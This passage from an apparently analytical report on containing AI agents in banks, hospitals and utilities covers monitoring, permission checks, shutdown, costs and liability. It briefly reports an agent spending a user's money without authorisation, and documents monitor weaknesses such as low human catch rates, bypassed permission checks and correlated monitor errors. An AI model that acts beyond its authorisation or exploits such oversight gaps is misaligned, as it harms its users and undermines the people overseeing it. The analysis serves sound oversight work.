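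Hospitals have already faced this conflict with human users. Many records systems have a "break-glass" function that lets a doctor open a file that is normally off limits. The doctor must give a reason, and someone reviews the access later. Giving an agent the same function would be a mistake, because a faulty agent could supply a reason as easily as a working one. It makes more sense to give the override to the staff on duty and let the monitor cut the agent's rights in stages. The agent in the example could lose the ability to open old files but keep forwarding new results while a person investigates the alert.

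This arrangement works only if such a person is available and staff still know how to route results by hand. Containment in hospitals therefore tends to stall at shutdown. A hospital can buy a shutdown switch, but it cannot responsibly let the switch trigger automatically until it has a fallback for every task the agent performs, including at night and at weekends.

### Utilities

In a power or water company's office systems, an agent that answers billing questions raises much the same issues as one in a bank. But these companies also have operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. These systems often stay in service for decades. The company may be able to update them only during a planned outage, and some no longer get updates at all. Many older controllers also carry out any properly formed command that reaches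 them over the network, without checking who sent it.

That last fact changes the relative importance of the six parts of the containment layer. A utility cannot give an agent narrow permissions on a controller that doesn't support permissions, so it has to put the check in front of the controller or keep the agent off that network.

In North America, owners of important parts of the power grid must follow cybersecurity standards known as NERC CIP. For the more important systems, owners must assess new security patches at least every 35 days, then either install them or write a plan for limiting the risk without them. The standards allow the second option because owners can't patch whenever they want. Owners must also be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and cut the connection. The drafters had human technicians in mind, but access by an AI agent running on a vendor's machines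 would probably count as a remote connection too. Utilities that follow these standards should therefore already be able to cut off an outside agent's access to their networks.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology. The agencies warned against leaving safety decisions to language models and told operators to plan for the AI's failure. They also preferred designs that send data out of the control network over those that give the AI system access to the network. The Five Eyes advice of May 2026, to keep agents to low-risk tasks, is similar but less strict.

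A utility that follows the advice ends up with an agent that studies a copy of the plant's data and recommends settings, which an operator enters by hand. This contains the agent very well, but because the agent takes no actions on the plant, the utility never builds the finer controls, such as permissions for each action or a tested way to take over from an agent halfway through a task. Containment for agents that act therefore stalls at the connection to the control network, before most of the layer is used. That may be the right place to stop for now, given the damage a wrong command to a breaker can do. However, the operator can become a weak point, because someone who has typed in 200 good recommendations is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

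### Evidence on readiness

Most figures on firms' readiness come from companies that sell help with preparing. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, and Infosys, which ran a survey with the research company HfS, sells IT services. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports the results of the Infosys survey. The business publisher PYMNTS has less of a stake in the findings but surveyed far fewer people.

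| Survey | Date and sample | Main result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Report of January 2026; 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all involved in their firms' AI programmes | 21% say their firm has a mature governance model for agents; 74% expect at least moderate use of agents by 2027 | Advice, including on AI governance |
| Infosys and HfS, in Business Standard | Report of 2026; 500 enterprises worldwide | 16% say their security could readily handle threats specific to agents; 12% are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data | IT services |
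| PYMNTS | March 2026; 60 senior technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion, a third of them in health care and a third in finance and insurance | The biggest obstacles to AI are structural | Business news and research |

The Deloitte figure depends on what respondents consider mature, and Deloitte defines maturity broadly, including limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and full audit trails. Even so, the gap between 21% and 74% is too wide to dismiss as marketing. Infosys and HfS interpret their results as evidence that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". Their 16% figure supports that, but their 12% figure is weaker evidence because a firm that refuses to give agents broad access to sensitive data is following standard security advice.

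These percentages also mix industries, so they cannot show whether banks and hospitals are ahead of retailers. PYMNTS did divide its sample by sector, but that leaves 20 executives in each, too few for a reliable comparison. KESQ's *Which industries are ahead in agentic AI* (2026) covers a Teradata report that compares industries. Teradata, which sells data platforms, blames fragmented, sensitive or disconnected data for holding all of them back.

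Clinton's findings are more directly relevant because they come from people who defend banks, hospitals and energy companies. Security chiefs in finance, health care, energy, defence and IT answered the same four questions in separate reports, and the alliance then used AI tools to identify the points on which all five groups agreed. One was that AI adoption is outpacing governance in every sector. Security chiefs in one sector described a well-funded programme, with review boards and a single deployment platform, that still could not keep up.

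This is expert testimony, not a count of firms, and the experts were asked about gaps, which made them likely to report some. All five sectors also preferred incentives to uniform mandates, a policy the alliance has long promoted. That finding deserves less weight than the practical complaints, which don't obviously serve anyone's agenda.

The US government may produce a better source. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, planned online listening sessions for April 2026 on what hinders and helps the adoption of AI and agents in health care, finance and education. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* asked applicants for a page on the barriers in their own organisation, and sought concrete cases of success and failure. The cases of failure would be useful because vendors' surveys leave out failed projects. In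 May a CAISI official, Stevie Bergman, said that papers and guidelines could come out of this kind of work, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). As of early December, CAISI does not appear to have published what it heard.

### Staff and tools

All three sectors need people who understand both the agent and the business it works in. A hospital needs someone who can read an agent's log and recognise when a run of opened files matches a busy night in the emergency department. A utility needs someone who knows what a relay does and how a language model fails. Few people have trained in both, and those who have can choose their employer. Security chiefs in all five of Clinton's sectors said that smaller organisations cannot carry the burden alone.

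One missing skill is testing. At the event where Bergman spoke, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, said that developers probably know how to measure AI systems reasonably well compared with many deployers. But the deployer knows which mistakes matter, so a test that either designs alone will miss something. Hospitals could only partly fix this by hiring more people unless developers also shared their methods.

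Tools for isolating AI agents are fairly good, but tools for monitoring them are weaker. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in September 2026, which keeps each agent in a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave, using separate hardware. In March, CAISI published a study of how AI systems are monitored after deployment. The study drew on practitioner workshops and a literature review, and it found the field fragmented, ExecutiveGov reported. A bank that buys one product to watch tool calls and another to watch payments may have to connect them itself.

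The largest gap is in containing agents that work together. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, examined 22 tools and found none that fully covers the risks of agents interacting, such as one agent's error spreading through a shared memory. They also scored 35 publicly described deployments and placed all of them in their lowest maturity band. Those scores probably make practice look worse than it is, because the researchers did the scoring themselves against their own framework, and firms rarely publish details of their security. The finding about tools is easier to believe, because a vendor whose tool fully covered these risks would advertise it.

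### Whether regulation slows containment

Regulation may be responsible for much of this. The April 2026 banking guidance left out agents, device rules make hospitals wait for manufacturers, and Clinton argues that handling one shared problem through five separate regimes multiplies costs without adding security. The security chiefs also complained that an annual assessment is a poor guide to a system that gains new tools between reviews. Preparing for that assessment also leaves a compliance team less time to monitor the agent.

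The opposite view is that regulated firms are ahead, because supervisors have made them control access and keep records for decades. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. He used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, so he knows those tools well and may be inclined to trust them. But Clinton's security chiefs, who have no such attachment, also judged that most of the controls agents need extend practices their organisations already follow. Existing controls that could be extended to agents include HIPAA's clause on software programs and grid owners' power to cut off remote vendors.

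How much of a head start regulated firms get from their existing controls depends on what those controls check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do, at the moment it acts. Regulated firms are strong on access control. A bank can say precisely who may open the supplier database, and it usually has a second person approve large payments. It is less likely to have a control that examines each of an agent's several thousand small steps and decides in a fraction of a second whether that step makes sense.

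Regulated firms probably start ahead of unregulated ones on identity, permissions and logs, but have much less of an advantage in approval, monitoring and shutdown that can keep up with an agent. No survey has yet compared the two groups well enough to confirm this. Regulation slows deployment where it restricts changes to pumps and grid controllers, but much of that delay improves safety, and the age of the equipment would cause a good part of it anyway.

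Banks are unusual because their new guidance forbids and requires almost nothing, yet their AI agents are still awaiting approval. Loosening the rules further would do little to help a risk officer who has to sign a statement that the controls are adequate. A stricter rule that defined adequate controls might let the officer sign sooner.

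## What containment costs and when a firm will buy it

A risk officer who knew exactly which controls were adequate would still have to find the money for them. For the payment agent, the bank first pays to build the controls and connect them to its ledger, then for computing, log storage, audits and staff to review held payments. The controls also slow the agent down and sometimes block a correct payment, and the bank forgoes whatever the agent could have saved it with wider permissions.

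Researchers have measured computing, delay and storage fairly well, mostly on programming agents. They know much less about the costs that involve people.

### Computing, delay and storage

Most of the computing cost comes from using a second AI model to check the first. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts a programming agent's requests to the operating system and uses a model to judge the critical ones, about eight times per task. The paper compares this system on standard software-repair tasks with AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, and AgentSentinel, which calls a model about 64 times per task. In *StepGuard* (2026), a model inspects every tool call in a set of simulated office tasks. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on 100 coding tasks in which the agent used extra checking routines learned from earlier faulty runs. Because the agent runs those routines itself, they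 only partly count as containment.

| System | Method | Extra computing cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | None | Minimal |
| AgentGuard | Checking routines inside the agent | 2.5% | 3.9% more time |
| StepGuard | A model checks every tool call | About 825 generated tokens (word fragments) per task | 2.53 seconds per task, 7.24% of total task time |
| AgentBouncer | A model checks critical requests | 38% | 79% more time |
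| AgentSentinel | Frequent model checks | 364% | 356% more time |

AgentSpec, AgentBouncer and AgentSentinel ran on the same tasks, and their cost rises with the number of times the system calls a model. The other two rows come from different tests, so they can't be ranked with these three. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found the same difficulty across the field. The largest group of studies discussed cost only qualitatively or in theory, and the systems with published figures solved problems too different to compare.

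The added costs are large in percentage terms but small in dollars. AgentBouncer added $0.0036 per task and AgentGuard about $0.004. At those rates, a bank running 10,000 tasks a day would pay roughly $13,000 to $15,000 a year, though a larger checking model would cost more. AgentBouncer also lengthened a task from 60 to 108 seconds. That delay would be serious for an agent that freezes stolen cards, though harmless for one paying an invoice due in 30 days.

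Logs also take little storage. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 1.1 kilobytes of compressed log per run on a single machine, so 10,000 runs a day kept for 30 days would take about 330 megabytes, not counting the documents the agent had read. Logs that an outsider can verify take more space. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) reports 16.9% extra storage. *Hearsay* (2026) gives a minimum of 1.08 times the size of the agent's own record, but its logger used 2.78 times the record's size in practice, partly because some agents rewrite their whole record at every step and the logger copied each version. In all three tests, the delay was a few milliseconds at most.

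Reading the logs is probably the larger expense. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find anything useful in them.

### Human review and wrongly blocked actions

If an employee spends two minutes on each of 200 held payments, the reviews take nearly seven hours, so the bank needs one full-time employee for this work alone. The evidence on what such reviewers catch is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

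Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A bank employee who signs for each payment would probably look harder. But Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to think about a decision when it is substantial and does not come up constantly. A bank might therefore get more for its money by carefully reviewing ten unusual payments than by glancing at 200 ordinary ones.

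Automatic checks also stop some legitimate work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check with two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about only the actions that the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that slipped through from 6.6% to 17%, although this comparison is based on only 52 examples.

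For a bank whose agents make 5,000 tool calls a day, a wrong-stop rate of 0.4% means 20 wrong stops a day, and 8.5% means 425. A programming agent usually recovers from a wrong stop in one retry by finding another route. A payment agent often has no other legitimate way to pay an invoice, so a person has to step in.

False alarms can also make an agent much less useful. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests agents that carry out physical tasks, an unguarded agent completed about 62% of safe tasks. With a guardrail that raised false alarms 26.76% of the time, it completed 45%. *Parallax* (2026) treats false alarms as the most important practical measure of a control, because users who meet too many of them switch the control off. A bank whose staff did this would lose the protection it had paid for. Some Claude Code users may already be doing so, since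 Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### Costs that nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published what it costs to build a containment layer in a bank, hospital or utility and connect it to existing systems. The closest figure comes from IDC's *Agent Governance Has Now Become a Core AI Investment* (2026), which reports a survey in which firms allocated an average of 16.7% of their planned AI spending to AI and agent security and governance. At that rate, a bank with an AI budget of $3.6 million would set aside about $600,000, but the category is broader than containment, and planned spending doesn't measure what the work costs.

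The price of the software is probably not the main obstacle. *SideKernel* (2026) lists about 20 sandboxes for AI agents that reached the market within about a year, and reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of programming agents run none. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability and a task that needs network access breaks the isolation. This continuing work takes staff time, which these studies do not record.

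No one seems to have published a fee for auditing a containment layer either. The paper on verifiable logs reports how long a machine takes to check a record, but an outside auditor also has to interview staff, test the shutdown procedure and write an opinion.

The value lost by restricting an agent is even harder to observe. *AgentSys* (2026) compared several defences on simulated office tasks and found that the strictest, CaMeL, stopped every attack but completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a current one might do much better. A real bank would lose the savings from all the work that the agent could have done but was not allowed to do. A bank that follows the Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks loses these savings every day without recording the loss.

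### When a bank will pay

With these gaps, any figure for the total cost is partly a guess, but the decision itself has a simple structure. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, starts from the ordinary business rule that a firm should accept a security project if its benefits exceed its costs. For one year of containment, the rule needs four quantities:

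- c is the yearly cost of the containment layer.
- d is the fall in the yearly probability of a serious failure.
- L is the total loss from such a failure, whoever bears it.
- s is the loss share, the fraction of L that falls on the firm making the decision.

Society gains from containment if d × L > c. The firm counts only its own losses, so it buys it only if s × d × L > c.

In an example with invented figures, containment for the bank with the payment agent costs $600,000 a year, of which $400,000 is fixed regardless of the bank's size. Containment lowers the yearly probability of a serious failure by 3 percentage points. A failure would cost $40 million in all. The bank would bear 40% of that, or $16 million, and suppliers, customers and other firms would bear the remaining $24 million.

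The total yearly benefit to the bank and everyone else is 0.03 × $40 million, or $1.2 million, twice the $600,000 cost. The bank's own benefit is 40% of that total, or $480,000, so it declines. It would break even if it bore a share of the losses equal to c ÷ (d × L), which is 0.5. Below that share, the bank can leave the agent uncontained even if it understands the risk perfectly. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise argues that underinvestment in cybersecurity can be rational when losses spill over onto others, and that these spillovers may be especially large in critical infrastructure.

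Real loss shares are hard to find because few people add up what outsiders lose. One estimate comes from the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which did not involve a failed AI agent. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 businesses, with the carmaker bearing over half the cost (a loss share above 0.5). Its share may have been that high because it lost five weeks of production. A bank that sends suppliers' money to the wrong account might keep working normally and so bear a smaller share.

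Most figures cover only the firm's own part of the loss. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the study covered 602 breached organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries. Joos (2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost more, at $5.33 million against $4.70 million for other incidents. If the bank in the example expected to lose $4.99 million of its own money instead of $16 million, its yearly benefit from containment would fall to about $150,000. Containment would then have to cut the probability of failure by 12 percentage points to pay for itself.

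The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending, described in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, gives a more general version of the rule for firms that can choose how much to spend. Under it, a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects without the investment. This limit holds for many ways in which spending might reduce risk, though other researchers have found exceptions. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) adds outsiders' losses to the model and shows that counting them raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of what outsiders expect to lose.

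For the bank, suppose the yearly probability of failure without containment is 5%. The bank's own expected loss is then $800,000 a year, so it should spend no more than about $300,000. Outsiders' expected loss is $1.2 million a year, which raises the ceiling by up to about $440,000. The $600,000 layer costs more than the bank's own losses justify but falls within the limit when outsiders' losses are included.

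*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that spends nothing on AI-specific defence until the AI's capability and the size of the possible loss together pass a threshold. Above that threshold, the firm's spending rises in proportion to how much AI it uses. A firm that counts only part of the possible loss reaches the threshold later, and until then it may run capable agents with no dedicated protection.

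The vendor has a similar problem when it decides whether to build finer permissions into its product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI model to several competing firms. The developer may invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit to those firms and their customers. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model concerns safety training and everyday errors, so it applies only loosely to containment, but a vendor that cannot charge for a better permission check also has little reason to build one.

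### Small firms and shared services

A smaller bank has less to lose but still pays the fixed cost. At a bank a quarter the size, a failure would cost $10 million in all. With the other assumptions unchanged, the variable cost falls from $200,000 to $50,000, but the fixed cost is still $400,000, for a total of $450,000. The benefit to everyone is only $300,000, so containment is not worth buying at this bank even if somebody else pays.

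If 20 such banks split the fixed cost, each pays $20,000 of it plus its own $50,000.

| Bank | Yearly cost | Benefit to everyone | Benefit to the bank | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, alone | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $480,000 | No |
| Small, alone | $450,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Small, sharing with 19 others | $70,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | Yes |

Sharing makes containment worthwhile for society once two small banks join, but each bank's own benefit exceeds its cost only when the group has at least six members. A group of three or four could therefore fail to form even though its members and their customers would gain overall. The large bank needs only one partner of any size, because splitting the fixed cost in two lowers its bill to $400,000.

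The calculation assumes that all 20 banks can share the entire fixed cost. They can share the gateway software, the monitoring rules and an audit of the product, but each still has to set its own permissions and name its own approvers, and each may have a different old ledger to connect. In this example, the arrangement fails if the connection work costs each small bank more than the $50,000 a year it has to spare.

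A vendor is the obvious organiser, because it already sells to many banks and can build a control once for all of them. Anthropic did something close to this for programmers in August 2026, when it made its automatic check the default on several subscription plans and stopped charging users on those plans for the computing it uses. They no longer have to decide whether the check is worth paying for.

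But banks that share a service also share its blind spots. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows why extra monitors may not help. If N monitors run on the same underlying model and their errors have correlation r, averaging their results leaves a fraction (1 − r)/N + r of a single monitor's error variance. With r at 0.3, 20 monitors leave 33.5%, and adding more cannot bring it below 30%. To reduce the error further, a shared service would need monitors that use different models or watch different data, which would raise the fixed cost again.

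### How far the rule holds

The least certain number in the rule is d, the rate at which the agent would fail without containment multiplied by the share of those failures the controls would stop. In the example, a 5% failure rate and controls that stop 60% of failures give 3 points. Laboratory tests provide some evidence about the share stopped, but nobody has measured the failure rate for a payment agent in a bank. If the controls stop 60% of failures, society gains from containment once the failure rate passes 2.5%, but the bank should buy it only once the rate passes 6.25%. On present evidence, no risk officer can distinguish that rate from the 5% in the example.

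A few years without a failure would be weak evidence that the annual failure rate is 2% rather than 5%, because 20 such banks would average one failure every two and a half years at the lower rate and one a year at the higher. Joos reports that 92% of the firms with an AI-related incident in IBM's study had inadequate access controls, but the study included only firms that had suffered breaches, so it does not show how many firms with equally poor controls had no incident. Nagaraj and Lee add that past attacks are a biased guide to the worst ones, because most attackers seek ordinary profits rather than target the whole system.

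This uncertainty puts containment at a disadvantage inside the firm. The 2015 study for Homeland Security points out that the benefits of security spending are losses that never happen, which nobody can observe even afterwards, whereas a new product brings in visible revenue. The study describes private firms as strongly biased towards projects that raise revenue.

The rule also treats each bank's failure as a separate event. If many banks use agents built on one model, one fault could affect them all, and one bank's failure could spread to others through payments and shared suppliers. Suppose these knock-on effects add $20 million to outsiders' losses. Containment's benefit to society rises to $1.8 million a year, but the bank's own benefit stays at $480,000, so its loss share drops to about 0.27.

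Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model a network of firms in which each firm takes account of trouble that spreads to others and comes back to it, but ignores trouble that stays with others. For two banks, where a failure at one raises the other's risk by half as much, their formula has each bank buying two-thirds of the prevention that would be best for both. A voluntary pledge would not help, because each bank's cheapest choice is the same whatever the other does. Only a required minimum or a cut in the links between the banks closes the gap. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

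Containment can also earn money. The bank might let a contained agent release small payments overnight but allow an uncontained one only to draft them. In the example, extra earnings of $120,000 a year would be enough to change the bank's decision. Anthropic reports that business customers using its automatic check submit about 25% more proposed code changes, but keener programmers may have been quicker to adopt it, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more useful software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) suggests another source of income. It describes sealed hardware that proves to customers that a guardrail ran, which increases delay by 25% to 38%, and argues that in markets with little trust, the confidence gained can outweigh the expense.

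Such earnings would lead firms to buy more containment, but they don't guarantee that the agent is worth running overall. Suppose the bank's risk function refuses any uncontained agent, and a contained one would save the bank $1 million a year. The bank pays $600,000 for containment and still expects to lose $320,000 a year from the remaining 2% risk, so it deploys the agent and expects to come out $80,000 ahead. Outsiders expect to lose $480,000 a year from the same risk. Unless they also gain something from the agent, the bank and outsiders together are $400,000 worse off than if the bank had kept paying its suppliers by hand.

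## How liability and contracts move the cost

A bank that would otherwise lose money by buying containment may still buy it if it could have to pay for other people's losses. Liability, a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, increases the share of losses that the liable party bears. Contracts then shift the loss again, usually on terms the parties agreed before the harm occurred.

### One failure, followed through the contracts

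Suppose the payment agent sends 400 payments to the wrong accounts over a weekend, causing the $40 million of damage in the earlier example. The bank loses $16 million in repairs and money it cannot recover. Its suppliers lose $15 million because their money arrives late and some have to borrow at short notice. Customers lose $6 million while the bank's payment systems are down, and firms that trade with them lose $3 million. These figures are invented too. The bank's loss share is 0.4, and it must be above 0.5 for containment to be worth buying.

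A payment to the wrong account does not settle a debt, so the bank must pay each invoice again, a cost already counted in its $16 million. The suppliers will find it harder to recover their losses from the delay, because US courts usually award little more than interest for late payment and purchase contracts often exclude indirect losses. Suppose the suppliers recover $3 million and the customers, whose account agreements contain similar exclusions, recover $2 million. The other firms have no contract with the bank and recover nothing.

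The bank then turns to the vendor. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at around a year's fees, here $3 million.

| After this step | Bank's loss | Bank's loss share | Does the bank buy containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any claim | $16 million | 0.40 | No |
| Suppliers recover $3 million | $19 million | 0.475 | No |
| Customers recover $2 million | $21 million | 0.525 | Yes |
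| Vendor pays up to its $3 million cap | $18 million | 0.45 | No |
| Vendor instead covers the bank's whole loss | $0 | 0 | No |

Having to pay outsiders gives the bank just enough reason to buy containment, but the vendor's $3 million removes that reason. If the vendor had disclaimed all responsibility for wrong payments, the bank would have stayed at 0.525 and bought the controls, but the vendor would have had no stake in them. A better contract would make the vendor's payment conditional on the bank running its side of the containment layer. With the failure rates used earlier (5% a year without containment and 2% with it), the bank would then expect to pay $960,000 a year with containment, including the controls, and $1.05 million without it.

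The table's last row shows an uncapped indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses without limit. It moves the 0.525 share to the vendor, which can fix the product for all its customers at once. But the vendor cannot set the bank's approval thresholds, and the bank no longer has a financial reason to set them well. A small vendor may also be unable to pay $21 million.

Indemnities between vendor and developer can run the other way. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, Anthropic's commercial terms require the customer to pay for Anthropic's defence, and any damages, when a third party's claim arises from the customer's inputs or from use that breaks the rules. For the payment product, that customer is the vendor. The software company HubSpot has a similar clause. Anthropic's terms for schools also accept no responsibility for features that third parties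 supply through its service, and a payment agent depends heavily on other companies' tools.

A cap binds only the parties who agreed to it, so a supplier could sue the developer for more than the vendor's contract allows. If the vendor has agreed to indemnify the developer, it must reimburse the developer for what the supplier wins. If the vendor recovers $1 million from the developer in this case, the bank bears $18 million of the loss, the vendor $2 million and the developer $1 million, while outsiders bear the remaining $19 million. The developer therefore bears 2.5% of the harm, although it is the only party that can retrain the model.

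### US law

Outsiders with no useful contract can sue for negligence, but they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their loss. US judges often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the example, a bank without containment fails this test because $600,000 of controls would have prevented $1.2 million of expected harm. If every victim could prove negligence and collect, the bank would buy containment, because it would otherwise face the full $40 million.

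In practice, most of the victims could not collect. Courts in most US states generally refuse negligence claims from people who lost only money and have no contract with the defendant. This economic loss rule protects businesses from unlimited claims, but it also leaves others to bear much of the loss when a bank's payments fail. The rule does not block claims from patients injured by a hospital's AI agent.

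It is also unclear what reasonable care requires with an agent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation, although OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of irreversible action. A court could find that OpenAI had taken reasonable care and leave the reporter to bear the loss.

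A defendant probably cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Blycha and colleagues point out that, legally, only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and that published incidents have put deployers on notice. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat surprising behaviour as evidence of weak safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

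Victims can win product liability claims more easily, because they often need to prove only a defect and not carelessness. But Haykel notes that US courts have typically classed software as a service, which falls outside those rules, though this may be changing. Carmakers avoided liability for most crashes involving automated driving until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a death. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would class AI systems as products. That change would help injured patients more than unpaid suppliers, because product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses.

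Vendors may also become liable as their customers' agents. In 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Kolt (2026) applies the law of agency (the rules for someone who acts on another's behalf) to AI more broadly in *Governing AI Agents*. He finds it useful for describing the problem, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret.

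Lawsuits have begun over the incidents of 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit in September over its agents' attacks. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That case concerns a developer's own testing, so it will not settle what a bank owes its suppliers. However, a ruling on which safeguards were adequate would give later courts a point of comparison for a bank's controls.

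### The European Union

The EU has done more for people who suffer physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products regardless of fault, and it treats software and AI systems as products. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform*, the directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so an agent that a hospital bought in 2025 generally stays under the older rules.

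If a defect stops the hospital agent from alerting doctors to a dangerous laboratory result and a patient is harmed as a result, the patient can claim from the vendor without proving carelessness. The court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. According to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, it can also presume the defect or the causal link, for instance when the vendor withholds that evidence, or when technical complexity makes proof unduly difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. Neither company can use a contract to reduce what it owes the patient, which should give both more reason to want containment for medical agents.

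The bank's suppliers gain almost nothing from the directive, because only individuals can claim under it and purely financial loss does not count as damage. Member states generally may not provide more or less protection than the directive does, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains, so suppliers have to rely on contracts and national fault-based law.

National preparations are also behind. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, and Faegre Drinker (2026) found differences already appearing between countries. One private party cannot sue another under a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to use the old national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

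Another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered the suppliers. The European Commission's 2022 draft applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, and to any type of loss that national law recognises. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have given the suppliers only limited help. They would still have had to prove that the bank or the vendor was at fault. A payment agent is probably not high-risk, so the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

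### What developers tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose what could hurt their value. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages on such risks out of 335. Anthropic told investors that it could face claims for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law and failure to warn. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that these claims could arise from a model's outputs, the actions of autonomous agents or how customers use the technology. Anthropic considers it an open question whether AI systems are products or services.

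In a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported. The company gave financial transactions as an example of agent actions that may be difficult to reverse. It also said it is unsettled when, if ever, an agent's action legally binds the organisation that deployed it. If a court decided that the payment agent could not bind the bank, a supplier who had relied on the agent's promise to pay early might have no contract to enforce.

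Lawyers write these sections partly to protect the company from later claims by shareholders, so the sections list everything that might go wrong and are poor evidence of how likely any of it is. But they show that Anthropic does not regard its contracts as a complete defence. A vendor or a large bank could reasonably raise this when negotiating a higher cap.

### Who should bear the loss

One view places liability on the deployer, because the deployer chooses how the AI is used. A bank, for example, decides whether to let software release its money, and it knows who its suppliers are. This approach also gives victims an obvious defendant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible.

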